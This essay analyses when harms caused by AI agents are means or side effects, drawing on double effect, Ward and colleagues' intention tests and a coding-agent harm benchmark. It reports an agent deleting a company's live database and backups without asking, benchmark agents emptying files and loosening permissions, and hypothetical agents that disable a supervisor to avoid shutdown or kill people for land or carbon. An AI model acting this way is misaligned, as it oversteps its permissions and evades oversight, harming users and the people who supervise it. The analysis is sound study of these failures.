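Two months later a similar thing happened to PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a mismatch in some login credentials and, without asking, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the company's live data and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that firms using the software lost reservations, and that some couldn't find records for customers who had come to pick up cars. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway, the cloud provider, restored the data.

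The agent deleted the volume on purpose, as a means of fixing the credential mismatch, and the loss of the live data was a side effect. When the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, a copy used for testing, and that it hadn't read Railway's documentation. If so, it overlooked the harm. But a language model wrote this explanation afterward, in answer to an angry customer, and it isn't a record of what the model predicted when it acted. The better evidence that the loss was a side effect is that it did nothing to fix the credentials.

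### Harm the agent could not foresee

A simpler machine may be unable to represent the harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal droppings and kept cleaning, spreading them around the house. The vacuum presumably had no concept of droppings, so a goal that gave great weight to hygiene would not have stopped it. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box across a room. Its designers left the rug out of its model of the world, so it dirties the rug by pushing the box over it.

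The 2020 paper concludes from cases like these that harmful side effects are more likely when a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developer or user did not intend. But they can also happen when the system's goal is exactly what the user wanted, because the system doesn't know enough. So a harmful side effect on its own is weak evidence that something is wrong with the goal.

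A harm can be unforeseeable to an agent but foreseeable to its designers. The box-pushing robot could not have foreseen the dirty rug, but its designers could have, and they overlooked it. Agents built on language models are trained on a great deal of text about rugs, droppings and databases, so few of the harms they cause will involve concepts they lack. More of the harms they fail to predict will be ones they overlooked, where they had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it.

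### What engineers call a side effect

When philosophers ask whether a harm was a side effect, they want to know whether it helped the agent reach its goal, whereas engineers usually want to know whether the user asked for it. The difference is easy to miss because the two questions often get the same answer.

The engineer's meaning of "side effect" comes partly from the need to measure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for AI agents, includes a puzzle in which the agent must reach its destination without leaving a box permanently stuck. It reports that most researchers measured side effects against an "inaction" baseline, meaning the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. They wanted to train agents to keep the difference from this baseline small. But the measurement doesn't depend on why the agent changed something. The plant supervisor's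 unconsciousness and the neighbours' illness are both differences from the baseline, so both count as side effects. The result the user wanted is also a difference, so somebody has to decide to exclude it.

Not everyone in the field uses the term this way. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur "in addition to the agent's intended effects", which is close to the philosopher's meaning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says they involve things an AI does "by accident or indifference", which would exclude harm as a means. It also observes that knocking over a vase is acceptable when you are trying to save someone's life, but knocking over an inhabited building is not. This resembles Mangan's requirement of a proportionately grave reason.

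The engineer's definition, which counts unrequested changes as side effects, is useful because a user who has lost a folder may not care whether losing it served some purpose of the agent's. A program can also check for unrequested changes by inspecting the files afterwards, without working out what the agent was planning. But an unrequested change can help the agent reach its goal, so it is a mistake to read a result about unrequested changes as a result about harm that did nothing for that goal.

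### The emptied file

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies "harmful success", in which a coding agent does what the user asked but also causes unintended harm. In the opening example, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines, without adding the same text again when it is rerun. The agent's script copies the text across and then empties the source file. The script passes a test of the task because the merged file is correct, but a second test, for harm, detects the empty source file. The user never asked for the file to be emptied, and Chen and colleagues call this a destructive side effect.

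Emptying the source file was a side effect in the engineer's sense but a means in the philosopher's sense. The script had to avoid adding the text to the merged file twice, and emptying the source file left nothing to add on a second run. The agent wrote in a comment that the line was there to avoid re-appending. It had other options, such as checking whether the text was already in the merged file, and a careful programmer would have used one of them. Emptying the file was part of the plan, although the user's loss of the text did not itself help the script, which would have worked just as well if the user had kept a copy elsewhere.

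The confusion comes from the word "unintended", which Chen and colleagues use for outcomes that the user did not intend. They asked human reviewers, for example, whether an outcome lay outside what the user would reasonably have meant. They did not ask what the agent intended, and did not need to, because their method examines only the final state of the files.

Their other examples include both means and side effects in the philosopher's sense. One agent gave every user of the computer full permission to change certain files, to meet a request that teammates should have "no access issues". Loosening the permissions was its means of meeting the request. Another agent's backup followed a link in the folder it was copying and included a file of private credentials. Exposing the credentials didn't help the agent make the backup, so it was a side effect in both senses.

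To build the benchmark, Chen and colleagues started with 200 harmless tasks that called for a shell script. A language model reworded each task slightly to bring out a particular harm, making the task vaguer or giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test to detect that harm. A second model then attempted the task. If it completed the task without causing the harm, the first model used the result to reword the task again, up to five times in all. Chen and colleagues kept a task only if the second model completed it and caused the harm. Of the resulting 1,046 tasks, they chose the 150 that language models rated highest for quality.

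Four stronger models that had played no part in building the set then attempted the 150 tasks. On average, they did what the user asked in 95.1% of tasks. In 58.2% of all tasks they did it and also caused the harm, and in 37.0% they did it without causing the harm. The rate of doing both ranged from 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

These percentages don't estimate how often coding agents cause harm in ordinary use, because all 150 tasks were included after another model had searched for a wording that would lead an agent to cause harm, and an agent had done so. Only 16.1% of the searches led by Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded with the first wording, and 64.1% succeeded within five. The results do show that wordings that lead weaker models to cause harm often have the same effect on stronger ones, and that a test of whether the task was completed will miss the harm.

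There are smaller sources of error in both directions. Three people reviewed a sample of 25 tasks from the benchmark, and a majority of the reviewers judged 84% of the tasks valid, so some of the recorded harms may not be real harms. Each task also tests for only one harm, so any other damage the agent did went uncounted. The tests can't distinguish means from side effects, so these figures don't show how much of the 58.2% was harm that didn't help the agent reach its goal.

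If someone restored the emptied source file before the script ran again, the script would add the same text a second time. An agent responsible for preventing that would have to empty the file again or find another way. By contrast, losing Grigorev's database did not help his agent with its task, so once he had restored it, the task would have given the agent no reason to delete the database again.

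## A test that separates the two

One way to find out whether an agent needed a harm is to undo the harm and watch what the agent does next. It is often clearer to imagine instead that the harm would have happened whatever the agent did. If another action would then have suited the agent just as well, the harm was a reason for what it did.

Ward and colleagues built their definition of intention on this idea. In its simplest form, which could be called the guarantee test, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were guaranteed to grow anyway, she would be just as happy not to water them, so their growth was a reason for watering.

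In another of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but if the car were going to burn anyway, he would still set the fire to get his money. The payment is therefore a reason for the fire, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

The test identifies means as well as ends. The coffee-fetching robot wouldn't need to get the beans if they were already on the counter, and it wouldn't need to resist being switched off if nobody could switch it off. Getting the beans and resisting shutdown, which might hurt somebody, pass the test for the same reason.

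The test also works when an agent fails. Suppose a robot surgeon operates on a patient who is certain to die without surgery and will probably die with it, and the patient dies. A guarantee that the patient would die without surgery does not make withholding surgery as good as operating, because operating offers a chance of survival. So the surgeon caused the death but did not intend it, whereas it would have intended the patient's survival if the patient had lived.

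### Testing the plant agent

The plant agent's two actions are easiest to test separately. It expects 80 a day if it leaves everything alone and 95 if it cuts the air. Suppose the supervisor were going to faint today anyway. The agent could then leave the ventilation alone, avoid losing 5, and still be certain that nobody would press the button. It would expect 100 instead of 95, so the fainting was a reason for cutting the air.

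With the air left on, the agent expects 80 from clean fuel and 90 from cheap fuel. Suppose the neighbours were going to fall ill anyway, from another factory's smoke. Clean fuel would still yield 80 and cheap fuel 90, so the agent would still burn the cheap fuel, and the illness was not a reason for doing so. Suppose instead that the plant was going to save the 10 anyway, because the supplier had cut the price of clean fuel. Clean fuel would then yield 90, as much as cheap fuel, so the saving was a reason for burning the cheap fuel.

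These calculations don't depend on how bad the harm is. The result for the illness would be the same if the smoke killed everyone on the street, and the result for the fainting would be the same if the supervisor only felt drowsy, as long as the drowsiness kept them away from the button.

### Several reasons at once

The simple form of the test fails when an agent acts for several reasons and none is enough on its own. Ward and colleagues imagine a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends, and to get a tax deduction. None of these reasons alone would persuade her to give. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she doesn't care about.

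Say each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the donation costs her 6, so donating is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she were certain to get the tax deduction anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 4, so she would still donate. The same is true of each of the other two benefits, so the simple test implies that she intended none of them. But if she were certain to get any two, keeping the money would be worth 8, and she would keep it.

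Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together pass the test, provided that no smaller part of the set would pass. Each of the three benefits belongs to a pair that meets this condition. The newsletter belongs to no such set, because any set that passes with the newsletter would also pass without it.

The plant agent needs this refinement once we look at its whole plan. Cutting the air and burning the cheap fuel yields 105, and the obvious alternative is to do neither. This is what doing neither would yield if some of the outcomes were certain to happen anyway:

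| Outcomes certain to happen anyway | Expected earnings from doing neither |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Illness | 80 |
| Saving | 90 |
| Fainting | 100 |
| Fainting and illness | 100 |
| Fainting and saving | 110 |
| Fainting, saving and illness | 110 |

Only the last two rows reach 105. The last row contains a smaller set that also reaches 105, so the agent's reasons are the fainting and the saving, not the illness.

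### Particular circumstances

The third step deals with luck. A spy in an enemy navy wants to send its submarines into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west, so he signals them which way to go. When the mines are in the east, he intentionally causes the submarines to go east. But his signal sometimes fails to arrive, and the submarines then pick a direction at random. If they happen to sail into the mines, the spy gets what he wanted without causing it.

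Ward and colleagues handle this by attaching each outcome to settings. A setting fixes everything that the agent's choice doesn't affect, such as where the mines are and whether the signal gets through. In the final version of the test, an agent intended to cause an outcome in a given setting if:

1. The outcome belongs to some set of outcomes, and the setting to some set of settings, in which the agent's action causes those outcomes.
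2. Another action would be just as good for the agent if it too were certain to cause those outcomes in those settings.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough to make the other action just as good.

At the plant, the relevant setting is whether the supervisor would press the button that day if awake. The plant would run anyway on the eight days in ten when they wouldn't, so the agent intentionally causes it to run only on the other two, which seems right.

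The third condition gives a stranger result for the fainting. If the supervisor were certain to faint on only the two days when they would otherwise press the button, leaving the air on would already yield 100. The other eight days add nothing, so the condition removes them. By the letter of the definition, the agent did not intend the supervisor to faint on those eight days, although it cut the air for the same reason as on the other two. Most people would say that it made the supervisor faint on purpose every day, as a precaution.

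The second version of the test is better for sorting harms into means and side effects. It depends on whether the fainting was a reason for cutting the air, and an agent that can't tell the two kinds of day apart has the same reason for cutting it on both.

### Causal influence diagrams

The formal version of the test uses a causal influence diagram, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes as a set of points joined by arrows that run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Some points are decisions, some are utilities (the quantities the agent tries to maximize), and the rest are other facts about the world. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

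Calculating with the diagram requires a rule for each point except the decision. The rule sets the point's value from its direct causes and an element of chance. The agent supplies the missing rule by choosing a policy, which determines its decision from what it knows. The formal test can make any outcome certain by fixing its value, ignoring its usual causes, and letting the rest of the model run as before.

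Let *π* be the policy that the agent follows and *π′* another policy that it could have followed. Let *Y* be a set of outcomes and *W* the settings in which we fix them, and write EU for the expected utility. The agent intended the outcomes in *Y* if, for some *π′*:

EU(*π*) ≤ EU(*π′*, with *Y* fixed in *W* as *π* would have made it)

and if no smaller *Y* or *W* satisfies the inequality. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the other policy if it got those outcomes for free. For the plant agent's decision to cut the air, the left side is 95 and the right side is 100.

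The model in this calculation is the agent's own picture of the world, which may be wrong. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model. So an agent can't intend an outcome it believes it can't affect, and the definition gives the right answer about Louis and his uncle.

The diagram alone can sometimes rule out intent. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the agent's choice doesn't affect the outcome, so fixing the outcome changes nothing. If no path leads from the outcome to the utility, fixing the outcome doesn't change what the agent gets. In both cases, the outcome can be removed from *Y* without affecting the inequality, so the minimality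 condition excludes it.

In the garage example, one path runs from Bob's decision through the insurance payment to his utility. Another runs from his decision to Alice's car and stops there. In the plant example, the path from the ventilation runs through the supervisor and the button to the plant's earnings. One path from the fuel runs through the fuel bill to the earnings, and another runs through the smoke to the neighbours' lungs and stops there. Anyone who accepts this diagram can conclude that the illness is a side effect without knowing the price of fuel.

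A path through a harm doesn't prove that the agent intends the harm. Suppose a court orders the plant to pay 1 a day to each of the four neighbours who fall ill. There is now a path from the fuel through the illness to the earnings, and cheap fuel yields 80 + 10 − 4 = 86. If the neighbours were going to fall ill and collect their money anyway, clean fuel would yield 80 − 4 = 76. The illness only reduces the plant's earnings, so it is still not a reason for burning the cheap fuel.

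Everitt and colleagues have a different concept that does apply here, the instrumental control incentive. An agent has one if it could gain or lose from controlling a variable separately from the other effects of its decision. The plant agent would gain 4 a day if it could burn the cheap fuel without making anybody ill, so it has an incentive to prevent the illness. Ward and colleagues show that a diagram allows for an instrumental control incentive under exactly the same condition as it allows for intention, which is that a path runs through the outcome to the utility. Finding such a path is therefore a reason to check the numbers. For example, Everitt and colleagues consider a system that chooses posts to maximise a user's clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have a reason to change those opinions.

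### Earlier versions of the test

One way to find an agent's intentions is to change a model of its decision and check whether its best choice changes. This idea came from psychology. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) aims to explain how people judge trolley problems. It draws each problem as an influence diagram, finds the best policy for the person at the switch, and identifies the best outcome that the person could foresee from that policy. The intended outcomes are the smallest set of points in the diagram whose removal would change the best policy.

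Suppose someone diverts a trolley from five people onto a side track, where it kills one man. Removing the man from the diagram doesn't change the policy, so his death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley will reach the five unless the man's body stops it. Here the model implies that the person at the switch intends the trolley to hit the man but does not intend him to die. This result depends on treating the hit and the death as separate events.

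Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also pointed out that a test has to consider the whole plan. In their example, one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch further along can send the trolley down an empty track. Someone who throws the first switch seems to be steering the trolley towards the five, but if they plan to throw the second one too, they are saving everyone. Ward and colleagues' test also considers the whole plan, because it applies to policies, which include what the agent will do later.

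The 2015 study compared its model with the judgments of 100 people recruited online. They read about a man called Hank, who threw a switch to divert a trolley in one of 11 arrangements of strangers and his brother. In every arrangement, they were more likely to say that Hank acted to save the people on the main track than to kill those on the side track. They were most likely to say he meant to kill when he saved no more people than he killed, or when he diverted the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 with three.

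These results bear on the worry that moral disapproval affects what people call intentional. The model starts with an observer who doesn't know what Hank wants. If Hank diverts a trolley away from one stranger and into five, a wish to save lives doesn't explain his choice well, so the observer has reason to suspect that he wanted the five dead. People's tendency to see intention behind bad acts may therefore come partly from reasonable inference about the person's goals. Such inference wouldn't explain the whole pattern, especially when everybody already knows what the person was trying to achieve.

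In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) replaced removing points with fixing them, an approach Ward and colleagues later adopted. They kept the idea of a smallest set, and used an example to show why testing single outcomes isn't enough. A bomber would profit equally from the deaths of two people at the same lunch table. If either was going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to profit from the other's death, so testing each death separately would imply that he intended neither.

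Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also noticed that the result can depend on which alternatives one considers. Suppose a philanthropist can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, fund one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. He values each school and clinic at 1, and either programme costs him 1, so he picks the first, which is worth 8. If the 5 schools were going to be supported anyway, he would switch to the second programme, which would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the schools pass the test on their own. The clinics don't, which implies that he didn't intend to help them at all, and that seems wrong. Comparing his choice only with doing nothing fixes this, because he would then change his choice only if both the schools and the clinics were going to be supported anyway.

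They responded by letting whoever applies the test choose a reference set of alternatives. Doing nothing is a natural one to include, and they suggest sometimes adding the action that society would regard as moral. In the plant example, this choice doesn't change the result. If the agent's alternative is to burn the cheap fuel but leave the air on, the fainting passes the test on its own, at 110 against 105, and the illness is still excluded.

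Ward and colleagues found a more serious fault in the next part of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, which defines the value an agent intends for each variable it means to affect. The intended value is the best one for the agent among those the action might produce. This works for a surgeon whose patient dies, because the best value is survival. It works less well for somebody buying a lottery ticket, who would count as intending to win the jackpot, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" would be a better word.

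The problem is worse when the agent can't bring about the best outcome. Ward and colleagues imagine a system that recommends videos and earns a reward when somebody watches them. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the system, though it can't make anyone fall asleep. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the system intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, so it doesn't intend the user to watch when its recommendations succeed. Ward and colleagues avoid this by dropping the requirement that an intended outcome be the best one.

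### Near-certain side effects

Under all these accounts, a man who blows up his own aeroplane for the insurance does not intend to kill the passengers. English law reformers have long used this example, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies the earlier definitions to it. The owner gains 100 from the insurance, while his alternative, going shopping, is worth 1 to him. He would prefer the passengers to live. If they were going to die anyway, he would still need the explosion to get his money, so their deaths are a side effect in the same way as the loss of Alice's car.

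No court would accept this as a defence to murder. In England and Wales, a jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain and the defendant realised this. Lawyers call this oblique intent, to distinguish it from the direct intent of someone who aims at the result. The American Model Penal Code has a separate category, "knowingly", for people who are aware that a result is practically certain.

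Under Ashton's extension, an agent that directly intends one outcome also obliquely intends any separate outcome whose probability exceeds some threshold, either given the action or given that the action succeeds. The second condition covers an owner who tries to collect insurance money using an unreliable bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they are certain to die if his plan succeeds.

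In the plant example, the agent's model predicts the illness as reliably as the fainting. If both predictions are 95% certain and the threshold for oblique intent is 90%, the agent directly intends the fainting and obliquely intends the illness. Ashton's definition therefore adds a category without blurring the line between means and side effects. It is also easier to apply, because one needs to know what the agent was aiming at and how likely the harm was, but not what value the agent put on the harm. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) suggests that where oblique intent carries the same guilt as direct intent, courts should find oblique intent easier to establish in an algorithm.

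One drawback of the threshold is that it excludes a harm the agent expected with 60% probability, even if the agent would have gone ahead at 99%. Lawyers would have to treat that harm as recklessness instead. The definition also includes trivial outcomes. For example, the plane's owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton concedes is "slightly strange".

### Watching what the agent does

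Ashton also notes that direct intent can be hard to calculate, because one has to know how much the agent would value situations that can't arise, such as an insurance payout without an explosion. This is simple for an invented agent that cares only about earnings, but for a real system, nobody may know what it values or what its model of the world contains.

Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition avoids this problem. The experimenter guarantees the outcome in the agent's actual environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was a reason for the original policy. At the plant, the experimenter could simulate a day on which the supervisor faints for some other reason and see whether the agent leaves the ventilation alone.

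The proof that this definition agrees with the one based on the agent's own model assumes that the agent is robustly optimal and that it departs from its alternative policy only for a strict gain. The second assumption handles ties. When the supplier cuts the price of clean fuel, both fuels yield 90, and an indifferent agent might keep burning the originally cheaper one. An observer would then wrongly conclude that the saving had never mattered. A slightly larger discount would break the tie.

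The observer also has to describe the situation in the same terms as the agent's own model, and has to change the outcome without changing anything else that matters to the agent. Even then, the behavioural definition applies very widely. A thermostat stops heating a room that is already warm, so by this definition it intended the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition is more appropriate for systems that are better described as rational agents.

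They first applied the test to a program that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put it right in front of the character, the program ignored it and kept running to the end of the level, which suggests it had not been running to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, did change course to collect them. Proving that the first program was not running to get the coin would also require checking every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which is impractical. The experiment shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for that program's behaviour.

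Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Much more capable models have since replaced it, and each demonstration was a single short exchange, so the results are now useful mainly for what they show about the method. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin unless he was allergic. They take this as evidence that GPT-4's first answer was meant to get him to seek help.

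In another exchange, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple instead. It was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it worked towards "monkey" first and moved on once the user had said it. This is the pattern one would expect of a means.

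### The translated explosive

The last demonstration went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When Ward and colleagues repeated the request with an added sentence in which the user claimed to already know how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused.

Applied mechanically, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach the user how to make the explosive, which hardly anybody would believe. The test gives this result because GPT-4 changed its behaviour when it became certain that the user knew how to make the explosive, so that knowledge counts as a reason for the translation.

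Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the user named the explosive, just as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. In that case it had not intended to teach the user anything. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the word "C-4" may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. Ward and colleagues think the teaching may have been intentional in the second case. The refusal alone doesn't show this, since a model that translates whatever it is given could know what the text was for and not care whether the user learned anything.

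The added sentence was supposed to change only whether the user already had the knowledge, but it also named the explosive, so either change could explain the refusal. A control would separate the two explanations by asking for the translation and mentioning C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request as well, the name rather than the user's supposed knowledge would explain the refusal, and the original result would be no evidence of intention.

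One changed sentence is also very little evidence. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a way to collect more. The method scores how strongly an agent's behaviour points towards a particular outcome, and calls this score the intention quotient. A score above an upper threshold counts as evidence that the behaviour was intentional, and a score below a lower threshold counts as evidence that it was not. If the score falls in between, a program generates similar scenarios, scores the agent's behaviour across all of them, and adds more until the score crosses a threshold. This repetition would reduce the influence of chance on the GPT-4 results, but it would not correct the mistake about the explosive, because the model would probably refuse every variation of the request that mentioned C-4.

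## Cases where the line is hard to draw

To apply the guarantee test, we first have to decide which outcome to guarantee. For the plant agent we chose the supervisor's fainting. We could also have chosen the lack of oxygen, the unpressed button, or the brain damage from a long faint, and the test doesn't give the same answer for all of them. This is the closeness problem. Some harms are so close to what an agent needs that calling them side effects seems absurd, even though, strictly speaking, the agent had no use for them. Fischer and colleagues begin their paper on Quinn with a line from the Talmud saying that you can't cut off a chicken's head and then deny responsibility for its death.

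### People who only need to seem dead

The traditional example compares two operations. One surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, foreseeing that the fetus will die. Another performs an abortion to save a pregnant woman's life. Traditional defenders of double effect hold that the death is a side effect of the hysterectomy but a means in the abortion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections to this contrast. One is that the death is a regretted side effect in both operations, and the other is that it is part of the means in both. Philosophers have proposed various grounds for treating the operations differently, but according to the encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged.

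Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, cast doubt on even the terror bomber as an example of harm as a means. As Fischer and colleagues explain his argument, the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have worked. In McMahan's more realistic version, the civilians hide in deep shelters until after the surrender, without their government knowing. If the bomber learns that the streets were empty, he has reason to bomb again only if the enemy will find out too.

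The argument also matters to lawyers. According to *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023), double effect is supposed to justify humanitarian law's distinction between terror bombing and strategic bombing.

Philippa Foot imagined a party of cave explorers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of the cave. Flood water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite that could clear the way. They might argue that they didn't want to kill him, only to "blow him into small pieces", and that his death was merely foreseen. Foot thought this ridiculous and believed that defenders of double effect would rightly reject it. But she added that they would have to explain how close a harm must be to the agent's aim before it counts as part of the aim.

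McMahan describes a "narrow conception" of an intended means, on which an agent intends only what it believes to be minimally necessary for its end. Hardly any plan strictly requires a death. For example, an heir who poisons his uncle for the inheritance needs only for his uncle to be declared legally dead. The doctrine of double effect would therefore forbid very little on the narrow conception.

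*Plans and their Accomplishment* replies that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by making them dead, so their deaths are his chosen means, but it concedes that this won't answer more sophisticated cases. McMahan also noticed that replies of this kind may count too many deaths as intended. If the bomber kills in order to make people seem dead, then someone who turns a flame-thrower on an attacker presumably kills in order to incapacitate him, and Aquinas's followers want to say that such a defender foresees the death without intending it.

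### Applying the guarantee test

The guarantee test gives the same result as this reply for ordinary terror bombing. If the civilians were going to die that night anyway, and the enemy government was going to hear about it, the bomber would not need to attack. Their deaths therefore pass the test, and so does their seeming to be dead. An outcome can pass without being necessary, as long as it is one of the steps by which the plan works. This also answers the objection that the plant agent only needs an unpressed button. That is true, but the supervisor's fainting is what keeps the button unpressed.

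Quinn discussed an example, credited to David Lewis, of a bomber who knows that the enemy's leaders are watching from far away. They will believe that the city is destroyed as soon as they see the explosions, an instant before anyone dies. This bomber would still need the explosions even if the people were going to die anyway in some way the leaders couldn't see, so the deaths are a side effect by the guarantee test. Quinn nevertheless thought the case was morally like ordinary terror bombing.

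The test also classifies the fat man's death in the cave case as a side effect, a conclusion that Foot called ridiculous. If he were about to die of a heart attack, his body would still block the way out, and the explorers would still light the fuse.

Whether the fetus's death is a means or a side effect in the two operations depends on the medical facts. A cancerous womb would still threaten the woman if the fetus were already dead, so the surgeon would still remove the womb, and the death is a side effect. In the abortion, the death is a means only if the danger to the woman would end when the fetus died. If the danger would last until a surgeon removed the fetus, the death is a side effect there too.

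### Two diagrams of one injury

Suppose that whenever the plant agent cuts the air, the supervisor faints and also suffers lasting damage to their memory, which wouldn't stop anyone from pressing a button. We can draw this in two ways:

- **One variable for the injury:** air cut → injury → button unpressed → earnings.
- **Two variables for the injury:** air cut → low oxygen → fainting → button unpressed → earnings, with another arrow from low oxygen to memory damage, which leads nowhere.

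The supervisor suffers the same damage in both diagrams. In the one-variable diagram, "injury" covers everything the lack of air does to the supervisor. If the injury were going to happen anyway, the agent could leave the air on and expect 100 instead of the 95 it expects from cutting the air, so the injury is a means. In the two-variable diagram, if only the memory damage were going to happen anyway, the supervisor would still be awake and able to press the button. The agent would expect only 80 with the air on, so it would still cut the air, and the memory damage is a side effect.

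Some diagrams are wrong. A diagram with an arrow straight from the air supply to the button, and no supervisor, would imply that the agent harms nobody as a means. But it would also imply that giving the supervisor an oxygen mask makes no difference to the button, which is false. Neither of the diagrams above has a false implication of this kind, though the one-variable diagram can't distinguish fainting from memory damage.

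This is not enough reason to always use the finer diagram, because we could keep refining it. Low oxygen makes the supervisor lose both consciousness and control of their hands, and the agent needs only the second. With enough variables, nearly every grave harm ends up on a side branch, and the formal test becomes almost as permissive as the narrow conception.

Ward and colleagues' main definition uses the agent's own model, so we could tell whether a harm is a means or a side effect if we could see the agent's variables. If a developer draws the diagram instead, they may choose, knowingly or not, one in which the harm is a side effect.

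The finer diagram gives better forecasts. The plant agent would go to some trouble to jam a window that kept the supervisor awake, but it would have no reason to stop a doctor from giving the supervisor a drug that protected their memory while they were unconscious. So "side effect" is the right description of the memory damage for predicting what the agent will act to preserve, though a supervisor without the drug would still suffer that damage.

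### Taking land and bodies

Now suppose a much more powerful agent wants land for its machines. It has no use for the deaths of the people who live there, but it drives them into a desert, where they die of thirst. The removal is a means (of the kind that Quinn called eliminative), because the agent wouldn't have bothered to drive them out if they had been about to leave anyway. Their deaths are a side effect of the removal, because the agent wanted the land immediately and would have driven them out even if they had been going to die of thirst a month later. But if the agent kills people where they stand because that is the easiest way to clear the ground, their deaths are a means, since killing them is how it clears the ground.

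An agent that takes people apart for the carbon in their bodies is more like the explorers in Foot's cave. It would still take them apart if they were going to die anyway, because their bodies would still be whole. By the guarantee test, it takes them apart as a means and kills them as a side effect. This is the explorers' excuse, and it is no better here, because nobody can survive being taken apart.

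We can accept the test without accepting the excuse. Dismembering someone is a grave harm in itself, so the agent does harm as a means even if we count the death as a side effect. An analyst will record a side effect if they list the harm as "death", but a means if they list it as "dismemberment". It makes sense to record the dismemberment as a means and note that it is always fatal.

### Quinn's direct agency

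Quinn wanted a version of double effect that would work even on the narrow conception of intention. His test was whether the agent deliberately involved the victims in something because their involvement served the agent's purpose, and whether that involvement contributed to their harm. The agent didn't have to intend the harm itself. If both conditions held, Quinn called the agency direct, and otherwise indirect. He thought direct agency needed a stronger justification than indirect agency that did the same harm, but he didn't think it was always wrong.

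This gives the same answer for both diagrams of the plant. The agent deliberately deprives the supervisor of oxygen because that serves its purpose, and the lack of oxygen damages the supervisor's memory. The damage therefore results from direct agency, whether or not it lies on a path to the earnings. The neighbours' illness still results from indirect agency, because the agent's plan does not involve them. The terror bomber needs his explosions to hit the civilians, and the explorers need theirs to hit the man in the cave, so both kill by direct agency. An agent that takes people apart for their carbon also kills by direct agency.

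Direct agency also includes acts that most people permit or admire. A soldier who throws himself onto a grenade deliberately uses his own body to shield his friends, and dies. Shelly Kagan pointed out that if somebody else had shoved him onto it, we would certainly say that the shover intended the harm as a means. It is hard to see why this should change when the soldier does it himself. Someone who uses overwhelming force against an attacker also deliberately does something to him that kills him. Defenders of double effect had explained why self-sacrifice and self-defence are permissible by calling these deaths side effects. If the deaths result from direct agency, as the encyclopedia argues, something else must explain why these acts are permissible.

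Quinn could reply that direct agency counts against an act only if the act would violate somebody's rights anyway. He introduced this restriction because competition and punishment often harm people whom the agent deliberately involves. McMahan's example is a summons for jury duty, which deliberately involves someone and limits their liberty. The restriction excuses the summons, and presumably also the soldier, who violates nobody's rights. But it also excuses someone who asks a rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, hoping lightning will strike him, because the request doesn't violate the uncle's rights.

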